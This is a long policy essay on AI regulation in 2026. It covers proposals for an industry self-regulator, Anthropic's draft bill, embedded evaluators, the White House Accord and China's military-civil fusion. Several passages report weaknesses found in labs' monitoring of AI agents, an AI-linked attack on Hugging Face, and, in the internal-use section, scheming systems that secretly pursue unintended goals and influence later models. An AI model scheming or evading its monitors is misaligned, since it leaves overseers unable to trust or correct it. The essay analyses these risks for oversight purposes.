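The parties had not reached agreement by December. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among ideas that people had only suggested.

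### A handful of members

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, whereas an AI body might start with five or six. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, raises this difference in *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026). If all members paid equally, each firm would provide about 0.03% of FINRA's income, while each of five laboratories would provide 20% of the AI body's. The real contrast is less extreme because large brokers pay more than small ones, but an AI body would still lose a large part of its budget if it drove away one member. As long as membership was voluntary, any member could threaten to leave.

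Thomas would address the problem by funding the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single laboratory could then cut the body's income, though Google is both a laboratory and a large seller of computing power. He would also give independent governors a majority of two or three seats and let the government supervisor define a frontier developer. If the body failed to write a rule the supervisor had requested, the supervisor could impose its own.

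Another part of his design works against this, because new independent governors would need majority support from the industry's governors as well as from the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would let the laboratories reject anyone they expected to be tough. He also relies on rivalry, since each company gains when the body enforces a rule that burdens its competitors. But five companies might equally agree to leave one another alone, which would be much harder for 3,200 to arrange.

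Thomas's best argument is that a private non-profit body would be less exposed to state domination. The president can now dismiss the head of any federal regulator at will, even at independent agencies, but he could not remove such a body's board. The body could also pay market salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and at that rate CAISI's regular budget would pay for ten.

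In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could work but doubt that a majority of public governors would keep it independent. Those governors may acquire conflicts of interest, a problem known as "composition drift". They see credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis, as the closest precedent for companies funding their own evaluators. They also argue that an AI body's inspections would often produce national security secrets, which no FINRA inspection has ever done, so foreign spies would target the body and American intelligence agencies might come to dominate it.

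Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work according to who pays. Only money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define what "safe" means, so the companies would no longer pay for setting the thresholds that their own models have to meet. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions such as RAND would carry out the evaluations. Contracts would tie the companies' money to access to their models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the outside money would come from. The obvious sources are Congress, which has kept CAISI small, and philanthropists, some of whom have invested in the laboratories.

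FINRA also enforces federal securities laws that Congress built up over nearly a century. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that AI has no comparable body of law, so an AI version of FINRA would mostly enforce standards it had helped write. The former Treasury official Graham Steele reaches a similar conclusion in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026). He accepts self-regulation as part of AI oversight, but not as all of it.

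### From private rules to federal control

The libertarian Cato Institute fears that a private AI regulator would gradually become a government one, as happened in finance. In 1934, Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which he hoped nobody would have to use. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to approve or change many more of the industry's rules.

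The courts have pushed in the same direction. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the case. Expulsion would have effectively shut the firm out of the industry, and the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand such power to a private body. A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would face the same objection. Closer government supervision would answer it but bring back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

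Cato would therefore create several small bodies, each attached to an existing agency. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The bodies would test models and develop standards, but only the government could block a release or impose a penalty. Cato admits that companies might look for the most lenient body, as banks did with the rating agencies.

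Supporters of a single body have proposed safeguards against drift. Thomas would let the supervisor edit only rules on listed subjects, and courts could review its edits. Hoefer would have any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

Cato's history gives limited support to the fusion argument. It shows a state taking control of a private regulator, partly because that regulator had performed badly. After 1975, the SEC could overrule the industry's bodies more easily, whereas fusion would have made it less willing to.

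### Amodei's agency and Anthropic's bill

Dario Amodei wanted the government to have the final say, and called for a federal agency, modelled on the FAA, that could from its first day block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Of the plans lab heads proposed that summer, his came closest to making regulation a check on the companies, because tests would be mandatory and the agency could act on the results without a company's consent.

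The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn gave the government much less power. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes how it would work:

1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the laboratories, which could pay them directly as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours.
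3. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but could not suspend it on its own authority.

No other federal agency could stop a model independently. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The shutdown of Fable supports him, because it took only a letter from the Commerce Department, and under the draft the department would apparently have had to persuade a judge first.

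That may have been the purpose. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Charlie Bullock, who thought it might make sense to weaken emergency shutdown powers if one did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. A president who disliked a company could easily abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this after its year with the Trump administration, and also a commercial reason to make its products hard to stop. In either case, a company that wanted to merge its power with the executive's would be unlikely to ask for a judge to stand between them.

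Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended court-ordered blocking but accepted that the draft could be better, and the company promised to revise it. A rival House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt dangerous models. By late November, no federal bill on audits or shutdown powers had become law, according to Tam in *United States*.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

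An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a laboratory with nearly the same access as an employee. Outsiders know least about how companies train their models and use them internally, and embedded evaluators could fill that gap.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first attempts. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

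On 12 September, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators permanently, and Altman soon made a similar promise. Amodei said the evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said the claim about strict control did not describe all its talks. It said it let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major cuts.

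OpenAI had kept tighter control over an earlier pilot. METR and Redwood reviewed its monitoring system between July and August and gave the company a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review led to repairs, but the evaluators had not verified them. As with CAISI's secret tests, the public learned very little compared with the company.

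The choice of evaluators caused a separate dispute. Anthropic's first evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent assessment, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A damaging report by an Accenture team could cost the firm far more than the evaluation fee.

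By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. METR's independence is easier to defend, but its small size is a problem. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security specialist who said that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and contrasted them with the large teams of examiners who work inside big banks.

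On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed laboratory. The voluntary, 308-word document commits the companies to follow safety protocols, set up internal teams to monitor their own work and accept outside auditors. Trump called it "almost a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to AP.

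Unlike the voluntary commitments that companies made under President Biden, the Accord does not describe the tests the companies should run, as Sarah Myers West of AI Now pointed out. When AP asked how the administration would monitor compliance, the White House did not directly answer. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law".

The signing ceremony made the government and the industry look like partners. But soon afterwards the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. This is some evidence that the state can still act against its partners, although the FTC's chairman also sits on Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep America dominant in AI.

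### Payment without choice

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep paid evaluators independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in separating evaluators from company funding.

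| Paper | Payment and independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, cooling-off periods in both directions, and an urgent search for alternatives to payment by the audited company | A summary or redacted report for the public and the full report for the company's board |
| Charnock and colleagues | Terms on access and independence that both sides agree in advance | A detailed report at least every three months, from which the company may cut only sensitive information |
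| Kalkar and colleagues | Compulsory fees paid into a common fund, whose administrator chooses and pays the evaluator | A public statement of the result and its limits |

Many of the authors have a stake in the subject. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, and Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote or provide AI evaluation. Their proposals would give evaluators more work but also subject them to stricter rules.

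The common fund deals with the main weakness of the credit-rating agencies, which had a reason to be generous because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. If an administrator assigns the evaluators, a laboratory cannot reward a lenient one with another contract. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, which would rule out ties like Accenture's with Anthropic.

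The comparison with medicines suggests that industry money does not necessarily corrupt oversight by itself. Drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, but they cannot choose a different reviewer. AI companies would also be unable to choose a different reviewer under a FINRA-style body with compulsory membership and fees, although they could do so during the voluntary stage that Hassabis proposed.

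A common fund would not stop evaluators from sharing the companies' outlook. Few people are qualified to do the work, and many of them know the companies' staff socially and share their ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues think that embedding evaluators in the companies may make this worse by letting the companies decide what independent evaluation is for. Charnock and colleagues argue, however, that some risks can't be seen from outside, and that evaluators keep some independence if they control the final text and can take serious concerns to the company's board. Both arguments seem right, which is a reason to place evaluators inside the companies but have someone else choose them.

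California passed two laws in September 2026 that could support such a system. Under SB 813, a state agency can designate organisations as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be verifiers must obtain the designation by 2028. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the enacted SB 813 does not mention the shield against lawsuits that AI Now criticised in 2025.

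SB 813 does not require companies to have their models verified, so a California laboratory that dislikes the state's approved verifiers can decline to hire one. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California's designation could still matter if insurers, customers or other states began to insist on it.

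## China's military-civil fusion and the comparison with the West

People who warn that Western governments and AI companies are merging often point to China, which has an official policy, called military-civil fusion, of joining civilian and military technology, industry and research. American politicians have described it as a system in which every Chinese company must serve the army. The Chinese state has great power over its AI companies, but it mostly exercises that power by other means, and military-civil fusion has been much less successful than its name implies.

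### How the policy works

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, hoping to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007. His successor, Xi Jinping, made it a national strategy and put more emphasis on what civilian companies and universities could do for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In January 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission to direct it.

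According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), China's leaders want the policy to give the army access to civilian technology and to improve an inefficient defence industry through competition from private firms. Officials have used the term less often in public in recent years, but their goals have stayed much the same.

Much of the policy consists of funding companies and inviting them to take part. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that more than 35 investment funds for companies involved in military-civil fusion had appeared since 2015, with a planned total of about $68.5 billion. Companies and arms makers have also opened joint laboratories. Baidu, the search engine company, has one with CETC, a state-owned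 maker of military electronics, where they reportedly worked on using AI in military command. The government also named a "national team" of AI companies and gave each a field to develop: Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech.

Since 2015 the army has advertised more of its contracts on public platforms, where private companies can bid. Working on advanced weapons still requires a special licence, which only about 1,000 private companies held in 2016. Companies with foreign investors could not get the licences needed to take part fully, which shut out many of the country's leading technology firms. The security company Qihoo 360 moved its stock market listing from the United States to China, apparently to show its loyalty.

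American officials have made the law sound much simpler than it is. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in 2020 that Chinese companies must share technology with the army "under penalty of law". Kania and Laskai found no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had cited a change to China's constitution, but he seems to have meant the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members and merely lists military-civil fusion among the party's strategies. China's legislature had been considering a law on military-civil fusion since 2012 but had not passed one when Kania and Laskai wrote.

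Other laws impose broad, vague duties. Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law requires citizens and companies to safeguard national security but doesn't define what that involves. An official could stretch such a clause to cover almost anything. Kania and Laskai add that the state could seize a particular technology without any law if it wanted to badly enough. But threats are a poor way to organise the thousands of suppliers who must cooperate over many years to produce an advanced weapon.

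### How much of it is real

Kania and Laskai argue that Chinese leaders talk so much about fusion because China has too little of it. By one Chinese estimate, only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did any defence work in 2019, up from less than 1% in 2010, and most of them had minor roles. The state-owned arms makers protected their monopolies, and most private firms could earn more from civilian customers. Some of the investment funds may never have raised all the money they announced, and others may have passed their money back to the state-owned companies they were supposed to challenge.

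Companies also resisted officials on matters outside defence. When the internet regulator demanded user data from Didi, a ride-hailing company, Didi stalled and then handed the data over on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. Kania and Laskai claim only that an order from Beijing does not guarantee that these companies will comply, not that they are independent of the state.

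Their paper relies on official texts, Chinese commentary and individual cases, and came out before the boom in large language models. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had better data. They collected 2,857 notices, published between January 2023 and December 2024, in which the PLA announced who had won an AI-related contract. "AI-related" covered everything from language models to drones and virtual reality. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find the notices, used other language models to extract the winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand.

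In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent organisation where they could identify one. They classed a company as state-owned if it said it was, and called the other companies "nontraditional vendors".

| Type of supplier | Number of suppliers | Known value of contracts | Average contract |
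|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies received about 63% of the money. CETC alone won 90 contracts, while the most successful nontraditional vendor, the speech technology company iFlytek Digital, won 20. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010. The army once bought almost entirely from a few state-owned companies, but McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether military-civil fusion caused the change. China's technology industry grew enormously in the same years and might have started selling to the army anyway.

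The figures probably exaggerate how private the suppliers are, since a company counts as nontraditional as long as it does not describe itself as state-owned. For example, Sichuan Tengden's sale of a complete combat drone to the army is one of the first known by a company outside the state sector, but a former engineer from a state-owned aircraft design institute founded the company, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. The notices also omit all classified purchases, and more than a quarter give no price. The study is therefore much better evidence that private firms take part than of how large their share is.

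A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 of the army's requests for proposals from the same two years. Most offered small budgets and set short deadlines, often three to six months. They described sensitive needs, such as finding American ships, in surprising detail, probably because the army wanted to reach companies that had never worked for it. The army would have little need to advertise like this if it could simply order companies to help. Outsiders cannot check the study's quotations, because the requests have disappeared from the internet and the researchers withheld their references.

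The companies that build China's most capable models feature more prominently in reports from 2026. In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training exercises. The PLA had also explored running Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks for software development, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer, several times, though nobody outside knows what they discussed.

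The visits suggest contact between the army and a leading laboratory, but an army's use of a model is weak evidence that its maker and the state have merged. The makers of DeepSeek and Qwen let anyone download many of their models, so the army can run those without the companies' help. It has even used models from companies that want nothing to do with it, such as OpenAI. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers with military links had trained their own systems on the outputs of American models. One PLA unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks.

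### How Beijing controls its AI companies

The Chinese state controls its technology companies mainly through means that have little to do with the army. One is the golden share, which officials call a "special management share", a stake with special rights that is usually 1% of an important subsidiary. It can let the government appoint a director or influence certain business decisions, and since 2015 the state has often used such stakes in private news and content companies, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

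On 4 January 2023, a fund backed by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. The subsidiary gained a new director that day who had the same name as one of the regulator's officials, according to The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent*. The same fund held small stakes in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and in the social network Weibo. Alibaba and ByteDance also develop AI models, but these stakes concerned online content, and the Alibaba stake was not in the part of the company that builds models.

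The American government's stake in Intel is much larger but gives it hardly any say, almost the reverse of the Chinese arrangement. Because the Chinese regulator has so little to gain from a higher share price, it has no strong financial reason to be lenient. Sayari (2026), which sells data on company ownership, thinks Xi probably meant the shares to create a mutually useful relationship between the party and the media and technology industries. The party came to rely on the shares for control once companies like Alibaba and Tencent had grown powerful.

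The party also has committees inside technology companies, but their influence is hard to judge from outside. Studies cited by Kania and Laskai found that even state-owned companies do not always follow party orders, and that many comply only symbolically. Among private companies, the political connections of the board or chief executive seemed to matter most.

The Cairo Review lists other tools, including model registration, cybersecurity reviews, rules on data and the allocation of computing power. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Registration lets officials hold up a product, much as licensing would, and they use it to police political content as well as safety.

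The campaign against technology companies that began in 2020 showed that the Chinese government was willing to damage some of the country's most successful businesses, even though it depended on them for jobs and growth. Regulators blocked the share sale of Ant Group, the financial company that Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma had set up, and barred Didi from taking new customers, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. They also fined other companies heavily.

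The Chinese state dominates its technology companies more than it partners with them. Beijing campaigned against the largest ones for about two years, and they had no comparable way to retaliate. They did have some leverage, since the government was easing the campaign by early 2023. The Cairo Review describes a paradox of control in which Beijing can compel its AI companies to cooperate, but too much interference would drive away the talented engineers and discourage the quick experiments it needs. It therefore expects the state to steer the laboratories without seizing them. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy. These are reasons for Beijing to show restraint, but they don't give companies any way to enforce it.

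### China as a reason for closer ties

Many Americans see military-civil fusion as a reason for their own government and companies to work together more closely. Kania (2023) told a congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that the policy was an important part of China's plan to overtake the United States, especially in new technologies where the American lead was not secure. To meet such a threat, Probasco and colleagues want Washington to reform defence purchasing, fund a wider range of research, and work with companies against deepfakes.

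The contract data support part of this. The Chinese army is buying from more kinds of suppliers, and it published about a fifth more AI-related award notices between May and December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. A country whose rival tries out new technology quickly has good reason to do the same.

But China designed much of military-civil fusion to catch up with an American system that it admired. Kania and Laskai report that Chinese experts regard the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion. Kania and Laskai also warn against copying Chinese policies that have not worked very well. If Washington responded by bringing its companies under closer state direction, it would be copying the weaker parts of the Chinese system.

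The threat from China also gives no general reason to spare the companies from regulation, because it can lead to rules they dislike as well as contracts they want. Probasco and colleagues argue that relaxing export controls would help the PLA, which wants advanced American-designed chips and uses Chinese models trained on American models. Chipmakers would rather sell the chips. Washington also has a reason to demand stricter controls on who can use American models, because Chinese military researchers train their systems on them.

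### China as a warning

David Sacks used a Chinese-style social credit system as an example of where merging companies and government leads. The Cairo Review describes the path in more detail, though it expects the American version to look different from the Chinese one. First, the government learns about the laboratories' work through reporting and tests. Next, it attaches conditions to some training runs and releases. In the third stage, laboratories join classified programmes, where they depend on defence contracts and the government can claim priority on computing power. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis.

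The essay adds that each country may prompt the other to tie its AI laboratories more closely to the state. If American laboratories seem to be part of a national security project, Beijing has reason to strengthen its ties with Chinese laboratories, and Washington can then cite that as a reason to do more of the same.

The way the American government handled model releases in the summer of 2026 gives this argument some support as a forecast, but it is much weaker as a lesson from China, because the Chinese state did not go through these stages. The Communist Party controlled the courts, the press and the army long before Alibaba or DeepSeek existed, and it never had to acquire power over companies by inspecting their products. Any serious safety regulator also needs the reporting and testing that make up the essay's first stage, and inspecting aircraft and medicines has not led other countries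 to party rule.

The Chinese example does support a narrower warning, that Americans should fear unexplained government power over companies, which can grow even without a partnership between state and industry. Beijing often gets its way by holding vague powers that it can use against any company at any time, so companies try to guess what it wants. The US Commerce Department relied on the same kind of uncertainty when it pressed Intel for shares and when it cut off access to Fable 5 by an unpublished letter.

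### The charge that the West already does it

The Chinese government has accused American critics of hypocrisy, and some American scholars partly agree. Kania asked readers of her Strategy Bridge article, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, to recognise both the parallels and the differences between the two countries' approaches. Her later paper with Laskai describes the parallels. American state money and private industry together produced the integrated circuit, the internet and GPS. China has copied the research competitions of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and opened an office in Shenzhen, a technology centre, similar to the Pentagon's outpost for commercial technology. Chinese scholars also call the American approach military-civil fusion.

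They also found that leading American technology companies sought military work more openly than Chinese ones did. Amazon and Microsoft competed for a Pentagon cloud contract. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had customers abroad and wanted to expand there, and a visible connection with the PLA could have harmed them in those markets.

The Chinese award notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, spread among many suppliers of drones, software and simulations. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four laboratories had a combined limit of $800 million. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since the first leaves out classified purchases and the second is a ceiling. Still, on the public record, the American military had more direct dealings with leading American laboratories than the Chinese military had with leading Chinese ones.

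The best answer to the charge comes from Kania and Laskai themselves, who call the rule of law and public accountability the most important part of the American model, and the part that China cannot copy under its present system. An American company can work with the military without much fear that the state will take its technology, and in a dispute it can go to court or to the press. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and kept seeking other military work.

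The punishment of Anthropic weakens this answer but does not refute it, because the company could refuse in public and have judges examine the government's reasons. A Chinese laboratory in the same position would probably have had to stall quietly, as Didi did, and hope that Beijing tolerated the delay.

Closeness to the army is therefore a poor way to tell the two systems apart. The clearer differences lie in what companies and citizens can do when the state goes too far:

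| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse the state? | Sometimes, by delaying or complying only in part. Open refusal on a security matter would be very dangerous. | Yes, and in public, but the government may retaliate, as it did against Anthropic. |
| Can it sue? | On paper it can challenge some official decisions, but the courts answer to the Communist Party. | Yes. Anthropic won one case against the government and lost another. |
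| Can the press report it? | The party controls the domestic press. Much of what outsiders know comes from official documents. | Yes, though test results and government orders may stay secret. |
| Can elections change the policy? | No. There are no competitive national elections. | Yes. Control of Congress changes in January 2027 after an election. |
| Who owns what? | The state owns the largest arms makers. The leading AI developers are mostly private, but a state fund holds small stakes with special rights in some technology groups. | The laboratories and the large arms makers are private. The government owns shares in Intel and dozens of other companies, but no known stake in a frontier laboratory. |

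## Whether safety requires close cooperation between state and laboratories

Critics of fusion want laboratories to be independent enough to oppose the state openly. The strongest reply is that handling some risks requires the two to work closely together. If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model, no fine or lawsuit will get it back. Testers without a security clearance cannot check whether a model has worked out a secret about nuclear weapons. An agency that visits a company once a year will hear about a runaway AI agent too late to help. On this view, safety requires close ties, and a government that kept its distance would leave companies to face hostile states alone.

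The reply is persuasive for some jobs and weak for others.

| Function | Cooperation it needs | What the state could do at arm's length | What closeness risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from foreign spies | Warnings about attackers, vetting of staff, advice on secure buildings | Publish a security standard and inspect against it | The protecting agency wants the model for itself |
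| Testing for classified weapons knowledge | Specialists with clearances, and full use of the model for some weeks | Report the result without revealing the secret | Nobody outside can check the result |
| Sharing threat intelligence | Regular exchange of tips about hostile groups | Require reports of serious misuse in a fixed form | Favoured companies get better tips, and officials learn about innocent users |
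| Responding to incidents | An emergency contact and a few days of joint work | Set a legal deadline for reporting, and start from the victim's records | Both sides play down an incident they handled together |
| Inspecting internal use | Continuing access to logs, staff and unreleased models | Require written reports and monitor the use of chips | Inspectors adopt the company's outlook |
| Ordering a halt | Very little | Issue an order under a law, with an appeal to a court | A state that needs the model hesitates, or uses the power to punish |

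To order a halt, a government needs authority much more than close ties with laboratories. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a letter. The Cairo Review argues that the main problem in that episode was that nobody had settled who decides, so cloud companies, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised an answer. It adds that unpredictable intervention makes open Chinese models more attractive to customers. Closer ties would not help with either problem, but a clear law would.

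Classified testing requires secrecy, but only briefly and among few people. A tester can tell a laboratory that its model gives dangerous help on a restricted subject without identifying the sentence that revealed the secret. Withholding that detail makes the flaw harder to fix, and the public has to trust whoever sees the result. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such work would involve nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts.

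In an emergency, a laboratory needs a fast way to warn the government, but that channel can be narrow. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the delay in delivering warnings from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. She suggests a version for a government AI project, but a private laboratory could use the same kind of channel without joining the government.

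### Keeping model weights from foreign spies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without the legal and commercial concerns that restrain its developer. According to the report, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because skilled spies try to leave no trace and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to disclose it.

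The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at the fifth can probably stop the most capable states. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached even the third level, and that companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top two. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's stronger conclusion that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help.

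The laboratories have since improved their security, but their public promises leave the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic then applied, which covered criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and states that use broad, untargeted attacks. Anthropic left protection against more serious attacks by states to a higher standard that it expected to need later.

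Money does not entirely solve this problem. A laboratory can hire excellent security engineers, but it cannot tap a foreign agency's communications to learn which laboratory employees the agency has approached. It also buys chips and other equipment from suppliers that a hostile state may have infiltrated. The International AI Safety Report predicts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

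Still, much of what the state knows about security is already written down. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), named after RAND's fifth security level, cites NIST's catalogue of security controls and an NSA specification for rooms shielded against radio signals. A company can build such a room without partnering with the state. Better hardware could further reduce companies' dependence on the state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protection against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes devices that would physically protect model weights.

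The state would then still have to provide warnings and vetting, but these create less of a conflict of interest than they seem to. Police protect banks from robbers without becoming lenient about fraud. In the threshold model, guarding a laboratory adds little to *T*, the loss to the state from blocking a release, while using the laboratory's product adds much more. The difficulty in America is that the NSA, which has the expertise to protect Mythos, reportedly uses it too.

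The Justice Department also set up a task force in November 2026 to stop foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The attorney general described the task force as a way to work with the chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which promotes the industry, but catching spies does not require working with the chair.

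### Watching what happens inside a laboratory

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that companies will use their most advanced AI systems internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Their main worry is a "scheming" system, which secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company used such a system for its own research, the system could influence later models. They also fear that a company could use advanced systems privately to gain enough power, unnoticed, to threaten democratic institutions.

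A regulator that tests models shortly before release would miss both dangers. An annual inspection might miss them too, since a company could start and finish a risky experiment between visits.

Some tools allow oversight at arm's length. For example, Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's secrets stay safe. But this method can't show what a finished model is doing on declared chips, so somebody has to read the logs and question the staff.

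Most of Stix and colleagues' recommendations are less intrusive. They want companies to decide in advance who may use a powerful internal system, to set up an internal oversight board, and to send relevant agencies a document on the system's abilities and safety tests before employees start using the system. The law may already allow some of this. They examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most, the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use.

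Another proposal is for companies to give the government transparency in exchange for energy and better security. This would get officials information sooner than a new law would, but it is also likely to lead to fusion. Officials would have to keep supplying electricity to get the information, and companies could stop sharing it if the government offered less in return. A legal duty to disclose would provide much of the same information without giving either side anything to bargain with.

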